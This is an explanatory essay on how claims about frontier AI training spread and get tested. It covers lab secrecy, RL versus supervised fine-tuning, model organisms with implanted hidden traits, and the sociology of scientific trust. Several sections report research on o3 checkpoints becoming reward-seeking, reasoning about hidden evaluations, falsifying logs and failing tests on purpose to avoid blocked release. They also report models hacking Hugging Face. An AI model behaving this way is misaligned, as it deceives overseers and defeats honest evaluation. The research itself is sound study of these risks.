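Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, along with "more prosaic improvements" to its data, tasks and rewards. They don't separate the effects of the methods from those of the other improvements. Most of their experiments used the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models, and they warn that other labs may get different results. They also say little about how Anthropic combines safety training with the much larger effort to make models capable, a detail that Buck Shlegeris thinks could be important for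 judging the risk of a model that hides its aims. Greenblatt welcomed the publication but thought it was far from enough for a reasonably complete understanding.

### Why the labs keep quiet

Anthropic removed passages from the public version of its Mythos risk report, some because they could help people misuse the model and others because they would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. Its technical staff can read the full version, and it promised to give some external reviewers access and ask them whether the cuts are reasonable.

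Greenblatt accepts that a company would probably hurt itself commercially by publishing alone, and he isn't sure that even a purely altruistic company should do so if its competitors wouldn't follow. A reader of Shlegeris's essay questioned why this applies to alignment, arguing that methods for making a model behave well seem less commercially sensitive than methods for making it more capable, and that the moral case for sharing them is stronger. Another reader replied that character training is already fairly open, pointing to OpenAI's writing about its behavioural guidelines and an open implementation that Anthropic had worked on.

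The first reader has a good argument when safety methods can be separated from methods for building stronger models. *Teaching Claude Why* describes a useful safety technique in detail and reveals little about how to build a stronger model. GPT-5.4 is a harder case, because the risk from scoring its reasoning depends on how much RL OpenAI used, and disclosing that figure would also help competitors. OpenAI could show it to a reviewer in confidence, but the public would have to trust the reviewer.

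Shlegeris knows lab employees who moderately changed their views on the risk of misalignment after learning private information about how their employers train models and handle misalignment. Others found that the private information made little difference. Shlegeris doesn't say whether those who changed their views became more or less worried.

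## What untested training claims do to safety research

Most safety researchers don't have the private information that changed those employees' minds, but they still have to choose what to work on. Their choice depends partly on what they believe about training. Someone who expects labs to build their most powerful systems with a lot of RL will worry about different failures than someone who expects better pretraining and careful fine-tuning to be enough.

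### The argument for avoiding reinforcement learning

The forum post *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* appeared about three months after OpenAI announced o1. Its writer had found few credible reports on how OpenAI trained its newest models, including o3, but inferred from those reports and the o1 announcement that RL was probably a key part of the training. The writer had hoped labs would stick to training models to predict text.

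According to one argument, a model trained to predict human text learns to imitate people, so there is little pressure on it to become much more capable than they are. Its training rewards only predicting the next token, so it has no incentive to deceive anyone as part of a long-term plan. Developers can get more out of it by having it use tools or reason in steps that people can read. On this view, RL on hard problems removes these safeguards. RL rewards planning, because plans help solve problems, and it does not limit the model to human-level ability. It also scores only the result, so the model may learn to write reasoning that looks sensible but carries extra information that only the model can use.

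The writer didn't object to RLHF, because they thought it made models more helpful without making them much more capable. One commenter asked why RL on human preferences wouldn't also teach a model to plan ahead. The writer replied that planning helps a model solve complex problems but does little to help it write a passage that a user will like. That seems right for short chats, but less so if people rate the outcome of a long task.

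The same commenter thought RL could make oversight easier. The commenter compared two equally capable models, a very strong text predictor that solves problems inside the network and a weaker predictor that learned through RL to reason at length in words, and preferred the second because people can read more of its work. Developers could also occasionally paraphrase the reasoning during training, which would destroy messages hidden in the exact wording.

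The writer rejected the comparison, arguing that labs should first decide not to exceed a dangerous level of capability and only then ask which method reaches a given level most safely. Another participant doubted that the reasoning happens in the readable text, since a large hidden computation still produces every token.

Labs have not made the trade the commenter had in mind. They use RL on top of ever stronger pretraining, and OpenAI researchers have found that better base models can do more without writing their reasoning down. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) raises a further difficulty by proving that RLVR allows the language of a chain of thought to drift without limit, while SFT doesn't. A program that checks only for the answer 408 gives full marks to any private shorthand that reaches it, whereas SFT penalises every departure from the example's wording.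 In Koller's experiments, the drift appeared when RLVR taught a model reasoning tasks that the base model couldn't already do.

The dispute over whether RL adds abilities therefore matters for safety too. If RL mostly brings out what a base model can already do, Koller's results suggest that the model's reasoning should stay fairly readable. If labs use RL to teach new abilities, they may have to choose between readability and performance, because he also proves that limiting drift limits the expected reward. That proof doesn't show that the loss is large, and a lab might reasonably accept a small one.

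Both sides would have to revise their views if their claims about training proved false. The writer assumes that models trained without open-ended RL will stay near human level. If pretraining and SFT could produce equally powerful systems, labs would lose little capability by giving up RL, but doing so would no longer keep their models below a dangerous level. The only remaining reasons to avoid RL would be the worries about planning and hidden messages. The commenter assumes that, at a given level of capability, an RL-trained model does more of its reasoning in readable text. If it doesn't, the commenter should give up their preference for RL. They said they would change their mind if they came to agree with the writer on points such as this.

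### Replacing reinforcement learning with labelled examples

Another proposal would keep the ratings that RL needs but drop RL itself. In a 2025 online discussion, its proponent argued that RL pushes a model to look for answers that exploit flaws in the rater. The alternative works as follows:

1. Turn the rater into a classifier that labels behaviour as good enough or not.
2. Run it over a large collection of examples of the kind of work the model should do.
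3. Train the model to predict the examples together with their labels.
4. When people use the model, ask only for output with the "good" label.

Bayes' rule shows both the appeal and the limits of this method. If the model learns the examples perfectly, then

p(y | x, good) = p(y | x) × p(good | x, y) / p(good | x)

Here p(y | x) is how often answer y follows prompt x in the examples, and p(good | x) is the share of answers to that prompt with the good label. Since p(good | x, y) can't exceed 1, asking for good output can multiply an answer's probability by at most 1/p(good | x). If a fifth of the answers are good, no answer becomes more than five times as likely. An answer that was rare in the examples therefore stays rare, whether it is brilliant or just a strange one that the classifier wrongly labels good. RL has no such limit, because each round starts from the answers that the last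 round made more likely.

An opponent thought the proposal would fail because it needs labelled examples. People want an AI that can invent a new kind of business and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help, and nobody has a collection of examples of that. Jeff Bezos founded Amazon without one. The opponent also challenged others to find a way, without RL, to outplay every human at a new chess variant in which rooks and bishops move at most four squares. A third participant suggested changing the rules in an old chess engine, and the opponent conceded that the example was bad. The engine shows that superhuman play is possible without RL, but it relies on search and rules written by programmers, so it doesn't support a proposal that needs labelled examples.

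The proponent accepted that nobody could realistically collect such examples for running a company, and guessed that developers would first train an assistant for executives and gather data from its use. The experiments comparing SFT with RL suggest a similar difficulty in getting examples, since SFT matched RL when an RL-trained model had written most of them. Someone could make the proposal more powerful by having the model write new examples, labelling them and training on them again. But that is close to rejection sampling, which Goldberg would count as RL, and it would bring back some of the pressure to fool the rater.

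If powerful systems need RL, the proponent should conclude that the method can align only weaker models, or that someone still has to make the RL safe. The opponent had argued that "don't use RL" would then amount to advice not to build powerful systems at all. If powerful systems don't need RL, that objection fails, and the remaining question is whether anyone can collect good enough examples.

Other groups plan on the assumption that heavy RL will continue. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that the group has moved its main effort from testing today's models for scheming to studying how trends such as RL on longer tasks will shape future models. Geodesic studies how well aligned a model is just before heavy RL begins. Its *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* includes the idea of a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which RL strengthens whatever is already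 common.

Geodesic's work is most valuable if labs pretrain a model, give it some SFT, and then apply a great deal of RL to that same model. But some companies now apply most of the RL to specialist models and distil those into a general model, and the largest labs may do the same. In that case, the general model's starting point might still matter, but researchers would also have to look at the specialists' starting points.

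### Model organisms and their training

Researchers who want to study an unwanted trait, such as a secret loyalty, can't always wait for a lab to produce it by accident, so they deliberately train a model to have it. Such a model is called a model organism. Other researchers can then try to explain the trait, remove it, or test whether their tools can find it.

Outsiders usually add a trait to a model for testing by fine-tuning the finished model on a narrow set of examples, whereas labs train on broad mixtures. Narrow training does little to constrain how the model behaves elsewhere, so its other behaviour can change in odd ways. The new trait may also break down easily in an unfamiliar context or show up where it doesn't belong. One researcher who implanted false facts in models this way found that they brought up the facts in loosely related conversations. Two colleagues then found traces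 of the facts in the models' inner layers before anyone had asked about them. These models would have been unrealistically easy to audit.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method matters. For the July version, they built 54 model organisms from two small open models of about a billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a fixation on submarines.

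They used seven training techniques. The most realistic one repeated the original DPO stage of OLMo 2, an open model, with examples of the quirk mixed in as less than 2.5% of the data. The other six added a separate stage at the end, as most researchers do. This stage used DPO, SFT on conversations that showed the quirk, or SFT on documents that described it, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data.

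A strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one, so the researchers adjusted the training until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. They also checked that an investigator who could only chat with the models rarely guessed the quirk, and left two submarine models out of the main results because their quirk was too obvious. Then they tried four tools for looking inside a model. One, an activation oracle, is a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity.

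The tools' success varied widely between versions of the same quirk, and a training technique that made one quirk easy to find could make another hard to find. The realistic version was nearly always the hardest or second hardest to find with activation oracles and with steering, which amplifies the difference between the organism and the original model. Adding unrelated data didn't reliably hide a quirk, although earlier work had suggested it would. When the team wrote the submarine examples differently, the quirk became harder to find, whichever training technique was used. Shuffling the data made little difference.

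In October, they extended the work to 61 organisms and another 96 made by distillation. Distillation also often hid the quirks better than a separate final stage did. These results are strong evidence against trusting a tool just because it works on one organism, but weaker evidence about how the tools would do on a frontier model. The organisms were tiny, their quirks were harmless, and two models that show a quirk equally often may still differ in other ways. The team also expects fully realistic training to give significantly different results from its own most realistic technique.

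### Damage and leaks in public model organisms

Some model organisms are unrealistic in ways that anyone can see by talking to them. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested three public collections and found that almost every organism had become less consistent in its preferences than the model it came from. Many were also worse at following instructions, even when their MMLU scores had barely changed. One model from AuditBench, a collection for testing auditing tools, used its reasoning section correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%.

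AuditBench trained some of its model organisms on documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4. Arcadia collected 18,584 responses from these models and found that 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or the fictional lab behind it. In a sample of 300 such responses, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the "flattery" model replied that it was PRISM-4's habit of offering personalised praise.

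One of AuditBench's developers replied that they had deliberately trained the models without reasoning, in a new chat format, which probably explained the broken reasoning sections. Their main results also came from other models. Another reader thought "fried" was too strong, because the losses on MMLU were small and some changes were to be expected. For example, a model trained to be poetic should follow precise instructions less well.

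The sceptic is probably right about the benchmarks, but the leaks are harder to excuse. Independent researchers in the same discussion reported finding similar leaks in many other public model organisms. When they gave an auditor a tool that looks for such leaks, the auditor found the hidden behaviour in AuditBench's models 73% of the time on average, more often than with any other tool tested so far. A model that became deceptive during a lab's ordinary training would have no such documents to leak, so the tool might do much worse on it.

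Arcadia distinguishes two kinds of realism in model organisms. An organism should behave like a model a company might release, which outsiders can check with ordinary tests. Its trait should also come from a plausible training process, which outsiders can't check nearly as well because they know little about how labs train. The group plans to build its best guess at a lab's post-training, including character training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* is among the works that have influenced it.

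An unrealistic model organism can still be useful. A safety method that works on a model much worse than any a lab would produce is reassuring, but only if that model is harder to deal with than a real case, and leaks make it easier. Some companies also let customers fine-tune their models narrowly, so experiments on narrow training apply directly to those models. One researcher objected that all training after pretraining is narrow to some degree, and that frontier models show the same oddities.

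Sometimes researchers can estimate the error. A developer of password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, compared fine-tuning with training from scratch on a toy task and found that locks added by fine-tuning were more fragile. He guessed that his paper had therefore underestimated how many examples it takes to restore the ability, by a factor of two to ten but not by more than a hundred.

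The same guesswork affects attempts to repeat a lab's successes. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2026 that using RL on realistic conversations to train traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behaviour on a wide range of tests. OpenAI didn't publish the details of its data or training environments, so Samyani and Jozdien made their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026). They reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, but got much weaker results on two newer models from other developers. They suspect that their data wasn't good enough for the newer models, or that those models had less room to improve. OpenAI's method may also work less well on other models, but nobody outside the company can check that without the original data.

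### Reward-seeking in o3

Answering questions about what happened during a particular training run requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model the developer saved along the way. A lab may keep them for years without releasing them.

One such question is whether RL teaches a model to care about its grader, which is whatever scores its answers. Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it works out what the grader will reward and acts accordingly. Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could cheat on a coding test but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. The model is reward-seeking, yet it does what its developers want. Meinke, who works at Apollo Research, worries about what it would do if it expected no grader, or one it could fool.

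An honest model and a reward-seeking one behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. Researchers from Apollo and OpenAI made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. If each copy then leans more than the other towards what it believes the grader rewards, their behaviour depends on those beliefs. The researchers used fine-tuning rather than the simpler method of putting the information in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise the test.

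They applied this to checkpoints from o3's RL training, taken before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but had to break the promise to complete a coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

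They found a similar trend on 14 coding tests, where the two sides supposedly disagreed about harmless matters of style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. To compare checkpoints, they used the difference between the two copies in log-odds,

ln [p / (1 − p)]

where p is how often a copy does what the grader supposedly prefers in one version of the documents. On this scale, the gap in the table grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. In the coding tests, the average gap rose over the course of RL when one side was the grader. It changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. So the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to the documents.

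This is direct evidence that o3 became more reward-seeking during this part of its training, but the size of the trend varied from test to test. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. The invented documents may also have had side effects. At the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less often than the model had before reading any documents, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty in general.

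Outsiders can use the method on open models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and didn't find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 presumably went through far less RL than o3. If reward-seeking grows with the amount of RL, both results could be right. The null result is weak evidence about frontier models, but it does count against assuming that any RLVR run will produce the trait.

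### What o3 wrote about its graders

In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published a related study at OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or monitoring that the prompt's scenario doesn't include. In one scenario, o3 reasoned about whether to lie on a form, then about whether "some 'hidden evaluation'" would compare its answers.

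Across successive checkpoints from the same part of o3's training, the share of chains of thought on alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on ability tests, but broader metagaming increased on both. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because metagaming also rose in a scenario where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

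The model also came to use "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be scoring it, which the team noticed only after extensive manual reading. Someone with access to only the finished model might have taken these words for noise.

They also compared the last of these checkpoints with the version of o3 that OpenAI released, which had been through alignment training. The results differed sharply between scenarios:

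| Scenario | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Failing a test on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The apparent success in the first row may mean that the model learned to behave well for good reasons or that it learned to stop mentioning the grader, and OpenAI doesn't yet know which. In the second scenario, where the model discovers that a high score will prevent its release, both figures rose. On an impossible coding task, alignment training reduced metagaming only from 62.1% to 58.3%. An outsider who tested only the released model could have measured the "after" columns but could not have known which behaviour came from RL and survived later training.

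Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. The team confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations. It also did not always lead to bad behaviour. In one scenario, metagaming increased during RL, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

### A theory of how training spreads a trait

RL can make a habit more common even if no reward depends on it. Suppose a model mentions its grader in 20% of its answers. Those answers are right 60% of the time and the others 50%, perhaps because thinking about the grader makes the model check its work. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the weight of right answers relative to wrong ones. The share of answers that mention the grader then changes by

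Cov(w, z) / mean of w

where w is 2 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and z is 1 if the answer mentions the grader and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance is 0.016 and the mean weight is 1.52, so the share rises by about one percentage point. If the success rates stayed the same, it would reach 86% after 50 rounds.

This is the selection part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to GRPO, first with a simple table of probabilities in place of a language model. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but a trait that tended to accompany quality became more common, closely following the equation, while one that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer. If no action showed the trait, training couldn't change it.

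*Physics of RL* uses another toy model to explain why reward-seeking might do well. A trick for one kind of task helps only with that kind, while asking what the grader wants could help with nearly all of them. The more varied the training, the more likely reward-seeking is to win, even if it starts out very rare. In the toy model, each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires roughly the same proportional increase in variety.

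In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* presented a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Teun van der Weij wrote the paper with colleagues, including Shlegeris and other researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework attributes the change in how common a trait is to separate training pressures, and the team checked it against real RL runs. The team aims to replace verbal arguments about which traits RL will spread with measurable quantities.

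Anyone can use the mathematics, but applying it to a frontier model requires knowing how often the model's answers showed a trait during training and how well those answers scored. In the example above, if answers that mention the grader were right 40% of the time instead of 60%, the habit would die out instead of taking over. Meinke explains a recent incident, in which models hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face, as reward-seeking that had carried over to a new situation. He argues that training surely never rewarded that particular behaviour. His inference is reasonable, but outsiders would need data from the training run to test it against other explanations.

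### Whether the missing details matter

Shlegeris thinks that safety researchers lose fairly little by not knowing these details, because most of what they know about misalignment doesn't depend on a lab's settings, RL algorithm or architecture, at least for models broadly like today's. As far as he can tell, no publicly known architecture change since GPT-1 has been important for understanding alignment. Outsiders can learn how RL works from open-weight models, and he doubts that the data mixtures their developers keep secret matter much.

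He does make exceptions. He wishes he had learned earlier about character training and indirect pressure on the chain of thought, and also that more RL on multi-step tasks wouldn't by itself produce massive gains in capability. He thinks OpenAI's staff knew the last point well before outsiders did, and notes that at least one published scenario of AI progress partly depended on such gains.

A good deal of safety research fits his view. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* examines which patterns of thought would lead to high reward and so gain influence over a model's later behaviour, and how likely each pattern was to begin with. A researcher can do this without knowing any company's secrets, for a typical coding agent that is rewarded for passing tests and scored by a reward model. The toy models of reward-seeking are similar. Outsiders could also have run Højmark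 and colleagues' experiment on an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. They found that a version trained to reward-hack was far more responsive to the grader's supposed wishes, with the average shift rising from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Shlegeris's view fits less well with research on model organisms. Szablewski and colleagues found that how training data is written, the sort of detail he expects to matter little, can change how easily a tool finds a quirk. His view also doesn't cover the o3 findings. General arguments gave researchers a reason to look for reward-seeking, but researchers couldn't have used them to predict that the gap would grow from 16 to 78 points, or that alignment training would reduce metagaming in one scenario and more than double it in another.

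He might fairly reply that these findings weren't secrets, and that he deliberately excluded other advantages of a lab job, such as access to models, from his estimate of 2.5 months. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, but the study of its reward-seeking came out in July 2026. For much of that time, OpenAI may not have had the answer either, because someone still had to design the test and run it on the saved checkpoints.

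## How the cases compare, and why such claims take hold

The six training claims reached outsiders in different ways, and some were far easier to test than others.

| Claim | How it spread | Who could test it | What settled it | How long it took | How much survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra compute should go mostly into a bigger model | An OpenAI paper, then the models other labs built | Labs, and outsiders at small scale | DeepMind's 400 smaller runs and Chinchilla | 2 years, and 2 more to explain the error | Smooth improvement with scale, but not the exponent |
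| A good chatbot needs RL | An OpenAI paper, a lecture and a popular write-up | Outsiders in part, but the full comparison needs a lab's budget | DPO and Meta's 2024 recipe settled the choice of algorithm | About 2 years | Feedback on a model's own answers is still standard, but PPO is optional |
| Reasoning like o1's needs search or process rewards | Leaks, a chart and staff remarks | Groups with a very strong base model | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months from o1's release | Very little, for problems with checkable answers |
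| SFT memorises, RL generalises | The title of an academic paper | University groups with an open model | Retests with other data, models and training lengths | About a year | A tendency under some conditions |
| RL only brings out abilities the base model has | An academic paper | Outsiders on small models, labs at full scale | Nothing yet | Still open after 20 months | Fits many experiments, with exceptions |
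| Labs keep training pressure off the chain of thought | Statements by labs and their staff | Only the lab concerned | The labs' own disclosures | Over a year | The aim, though three labs broke the rule by accident |

None of the six claims held up exactly as first stated. This is weak evidence about training claims in general, because all six were disputed, and people don't dispute claims that are plainly right.

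The table is more useful for seeing what speeds up a correction. A cheap test helps but isn't enough. University groups have been able to study whether RL adds abilities since the claim first appeared, and they still disagree. A rival with its own reasons to publish seems to help more. DeepMind and DeepSeek each published a description of their own model that overturned a belief about how to train strong models.

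Philosophers and sociologists have studied the same difficulties in particle physics, laser building, missile guidance and climate modelling, and some of their findings apply here.

### Taking someone's word

Nobody can check everything they believe. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that if person B has good reason to think that person A has good reason to believe something, B can rationally believe it too, even if B couldn't understand A's evidence. Experts depend on each other in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples is a physics experiment that took well over a hundred person-years. The resulting paper had 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. An employee of a frontier lab is probably in that position with most of the lab's results.

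But Hardwig added that however many people vouch for one another, someone among them must have the evidence. In the chain-of-thought case, this condition apparently wasn't met. OpenAI's staff knew the company's policy of keeping training pressure off the chain of thought, and listeners took the policy for a fact about the training runs, but it seems that nobody had checked those runs thoroughly. Asking speakers how they knew would have been more useful than asking how senior they were.

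Hardwig also listed reasons for a layperson to distrust an expert. The expert may, for example, have an interest in the outcome or be covering for colleagues. He thought these reasons matter less among experts, because they can test each other's arguments, so that biased colleagues "will be found out". This is reassuring about a training method that a rival lab can try, but not about what happened during a particular company's training run, where even the best researcher at another lab is a layperson.

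A speaker's confidence is also a poor guide. MacKenzie (1998) argued in *The Certainty Trough* that the people closest to a technology do not necessarily trust it most. In his best-known example, missile guidance, the engineers who produced the accuracy figures had doubts because they knew what had gone into those figures. People hostile to the technology also had doubts. The most certain were the people in between, who were committed to the technology or used it without building it themselves.

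The argument that chatbots need RL fits MacKenzie's pattern fairly well. Schulman, who had led the development of PPO, was more cautious than Goldberg, who took the argument from Schulman's lecture. But Goldberg defines RL broadly, which makes his claim weaker than it sounds. The Llama 2 team also became more enthusiastic about RL after building with it, the opposite of what the pattern would suggest.

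The people who build a model aren't always the best judges of it, either. Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and found that they were sometimes worse than users at spotting their models' faults. She also found it hard to separate builders from users, since people at several sites contribute to one model. The distinction is similarly unclear at a frontier lab, where a researcher who runs RL is a user of someone else's base model and may know little about what went into its pretraining.

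### Copying someone else's result

A published method can also be hard to judge if readers can't get it to work. The sociologist Harry Collins studied this in the early 1970s by following a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to seven laboratories in Britain. Although there was soon a considerable literature on the device, Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he had spoken to had built one from written sources alone. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning someone who had a working laser, or by taking on someone who had worked with one. Four of the twelve links he traced involved a person moving for a long period. One group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

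Collins said in Physics Today's interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that one of the missing details was the length of the wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode, which had to be short. A visitor would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, but someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put such a heavy object on the bench, which made the wire too long. Builders also worried about details that hardly mattered. Collins found that one laboratory couldn't machine its electrodes to the prescribed curve, while an American one had used aluminium banister rail. Skills and details like these, which people pass on in person but don't or can't write down, are called tacit knowledge.

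In the o1 case, the missing detail was the strength of the base model, since RL had failed on DeepSeek's own smaller models. Someone at a lab that always starts from a very strong model might never think to mention the model's strength.

Tacit knowledge is probably a smaller obstacle in AI than it was with lasers, because anyone can copy code and weights exactly. People can also rediscover a method without help. Collins noted that a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with an improved version of the laser. DeepSeek seems to have rediscovered some of the ideas behind o1. But the delay can be much longer. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) described Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, which other physicists took about 20 years to repeat. He suggested that adding a little information to experimental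 reports would help.

The laser builders knew when they had failed because the laser didn't work. A failed replication is harder to interpret when nobody knows what the right result is. Researchers need a competent experiment to find the right result, but they may need to know the right result to judge whether the experiment was competent. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. Hardwig quotes a simple version from Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch, in which a layperson who somehow got into a laboratory and contradicted established science could "rightly assume that he had made a mistake".

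Both sides of the dispute over whether RL adds abilities can explain away results that count against them. If an experiment finds no new abilities, someone who believes in RL can always reply that the training was too short or too narrow. A sceptic can always respond to a positive result by saying that the base model would have solved the same problems with more attempts. The believer can also say that the results would be different at a frontier lab, which no outsider can test.

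Porian and colleagues escaped the regress when they studied the rule for balancing model size and data. Because they reproduced both Kaplan's result and DeepMind's, it would be hard to blame their disagreement with Kaplan on incompetence. But this only works if the original experiment is well described and small enough to repeat.

### How a group settles on a wrong answer

Even careful people can reach a wrong answer together if they see each other's decisions but not the evidence behind them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can happen through an informational cascade, which begins when it makes sense for a person to ignore their own information and do what the people before them did.

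Suppose researchers choose in turn between two training methods, each equally likely to be the better one. Before choosing, each researcher runs a test that identifies the better method two times in three. They can see which method earlier researchers chose, but not their test results.

1. The first researcher follows their own test.
2. If the second researcher's test agrees with the first choice, they choose the same method. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, and in this example they follow their own test.
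3. If the first two chose the same method, the odds in its favour are 4 to 1. A contrary test would only cut them to 2 to 1, so the third researcher chooses that method whatever their own test shows.
4. The third choice therefore gives the fourth researcher no new information. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them.

If the first two researchers disagree, their evidence cancels out and the process starts again with the third. For any such pair, the chance that both tests are right is 4/9, the chance that both are wrong is 1/9, and the chance that they disagree is 4/9. The share of cascades that settle on the worse method is therefore

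(1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5

The exact figure depends on how researchers break ties. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, they toss a coin, which raises the share of wrong cascades to 2/7 because the second researcher sometimes goes against their own test result.

In this example, a thousand researchers who all agree are wrong 20% of the time. If just five of them had shared their test results and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong 21% of the time. If 51 had done so, they would have been wrong less than 1% of the time. Nearly all the thousand tests go to waste because nobody else sees the results.

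Something like a cascade may have happened after GPT-3, when other companies built larger models without using much more text. They could see each other's models but not all of the experiments behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues also predicted that cascades break easily when new public information arrives, because they rest on little information, and DeepMind's paper did change the standard advice. But the companies also had Kaplan's published rule to follow. It would have been a cascade in the strict sense only if some of them had set aside contrary evidence of their own, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

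Real people also follow the crowd less than the model predicts. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, had volunteers make such choices in the laboratory. In 60 sequences of 40 people, with private signals that were right two times in three, a cascade formed and lasted to the end only 8 times. Across all of their experiments, 84% of people who broke a cascade had a signal that contradicted it, and groups that switched sides more often went from wrong to right than the reverse. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained their volunteers' choices much better than the careful reasoning assumed in the theory.

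This is encouraging, but everyone in those experiments had a private signal. Many outsiders have no private evidence about frontier training. If a popular belief about it is wrong, they have nothing that would lead them to reject it, so it may last longer than a wrong cascade in the laboratory.

### Many speakers, one witness

Some people who pass on a claim have not tested it. Suppose a researcher at a lab says in a talk that a method is essential. If a researcher would be twice as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false, a listener who starts with even odds should give the claim a probability of 67%. How much repetition adds to this evidence depends on whether the people repeating the claim would have noticed if it were false.

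| What the listener hears | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One talk | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The talk, and five people who would repeat it whether or not it was true | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The talk, and five people who would each repeat it 60% of the time if true and 50% if false | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| Six independent talks | 64 to 1 | 98% |

Schulman's lecture reached people through Goldberg's write-up, a news summary and long comment threads. Someone who met the argument in all three places might have thought the whole field agreed, though it came from one person. Leo Gao's 2021 forum post could count as a second source, if Schulman hadn't got the idea from it. Both men explained their reasoning, so readers could examine the premises and other researchers could test them, whereas someone told only that "you need RL" has no premises to examine.

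Experiments can overlap in the same way. Ten papers that all test the same Qwen model on the same old benchmark do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

### What labs leave out

Speakers can also mislead listeners without saying anything false. Nearly all of the laser scientists told Collins at first that anyone was welcome to look around. When he asked more detailed questions, he learned that some would answer a visitor's questions but not volunteer anything, which works because a visitor doesn't know what to ask. One said he had always told the truth, "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." A scientist at the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it.

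AI companies have a similar choice about what to publish, and they mostly publish what worked. Suppose ten labs try a method and three get it to work. If only those three announce it, an outsider hears of three attempts and three successes. DeepSeek's account of what hadn't worked for R1 was a rare exception. Companies have innocent reasons for not reporting failures as well as commercial ones. Failures take time to write up, and because of the experimenter's regress, a team often can't tell whether the method was bad or the team had misapplied it.

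A lab may also gain from its rivals' mistakes. If Shlegeris is right that people at OpenAI knew about the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them, OpenAI left its own faulty advice uncorrected for some time while competitors trained models that were too large for their data. That would have helped OpenAI, but there is no evidence that OpenAI intended it. A lab can also keep an advantage without realising it has one, as OpenAI reportedly did with RL on chains of thought.

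In the laser study, the most advanced British laboratory was also the most helpful. Collins thought this was because it was so far ahead of the universities that it had little to fear from them, while they were wary of each other. One laboratory lost perhaps six months and £2,000 on an electrode problem that another in Britain had already solved. In AI, the leading companies are among the most secretive. Their lead of a few months over well-funded competitors is much less secure than the British laboratory's was. DeepSeek, which was catching up, published the most useful account of how to train a reasoning model.

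### When insiders are right

All this could make outsiders too suspicious of the labs. Only three of the six claims in the table came from labs. Academics made two of the others, and the sixth, that o1 needed search or process rewards, was largely outsiders' guesswork. Many of them would have done better to take OpenAI's statements about large-scale RL at face value than to look for a cleverer explanation.

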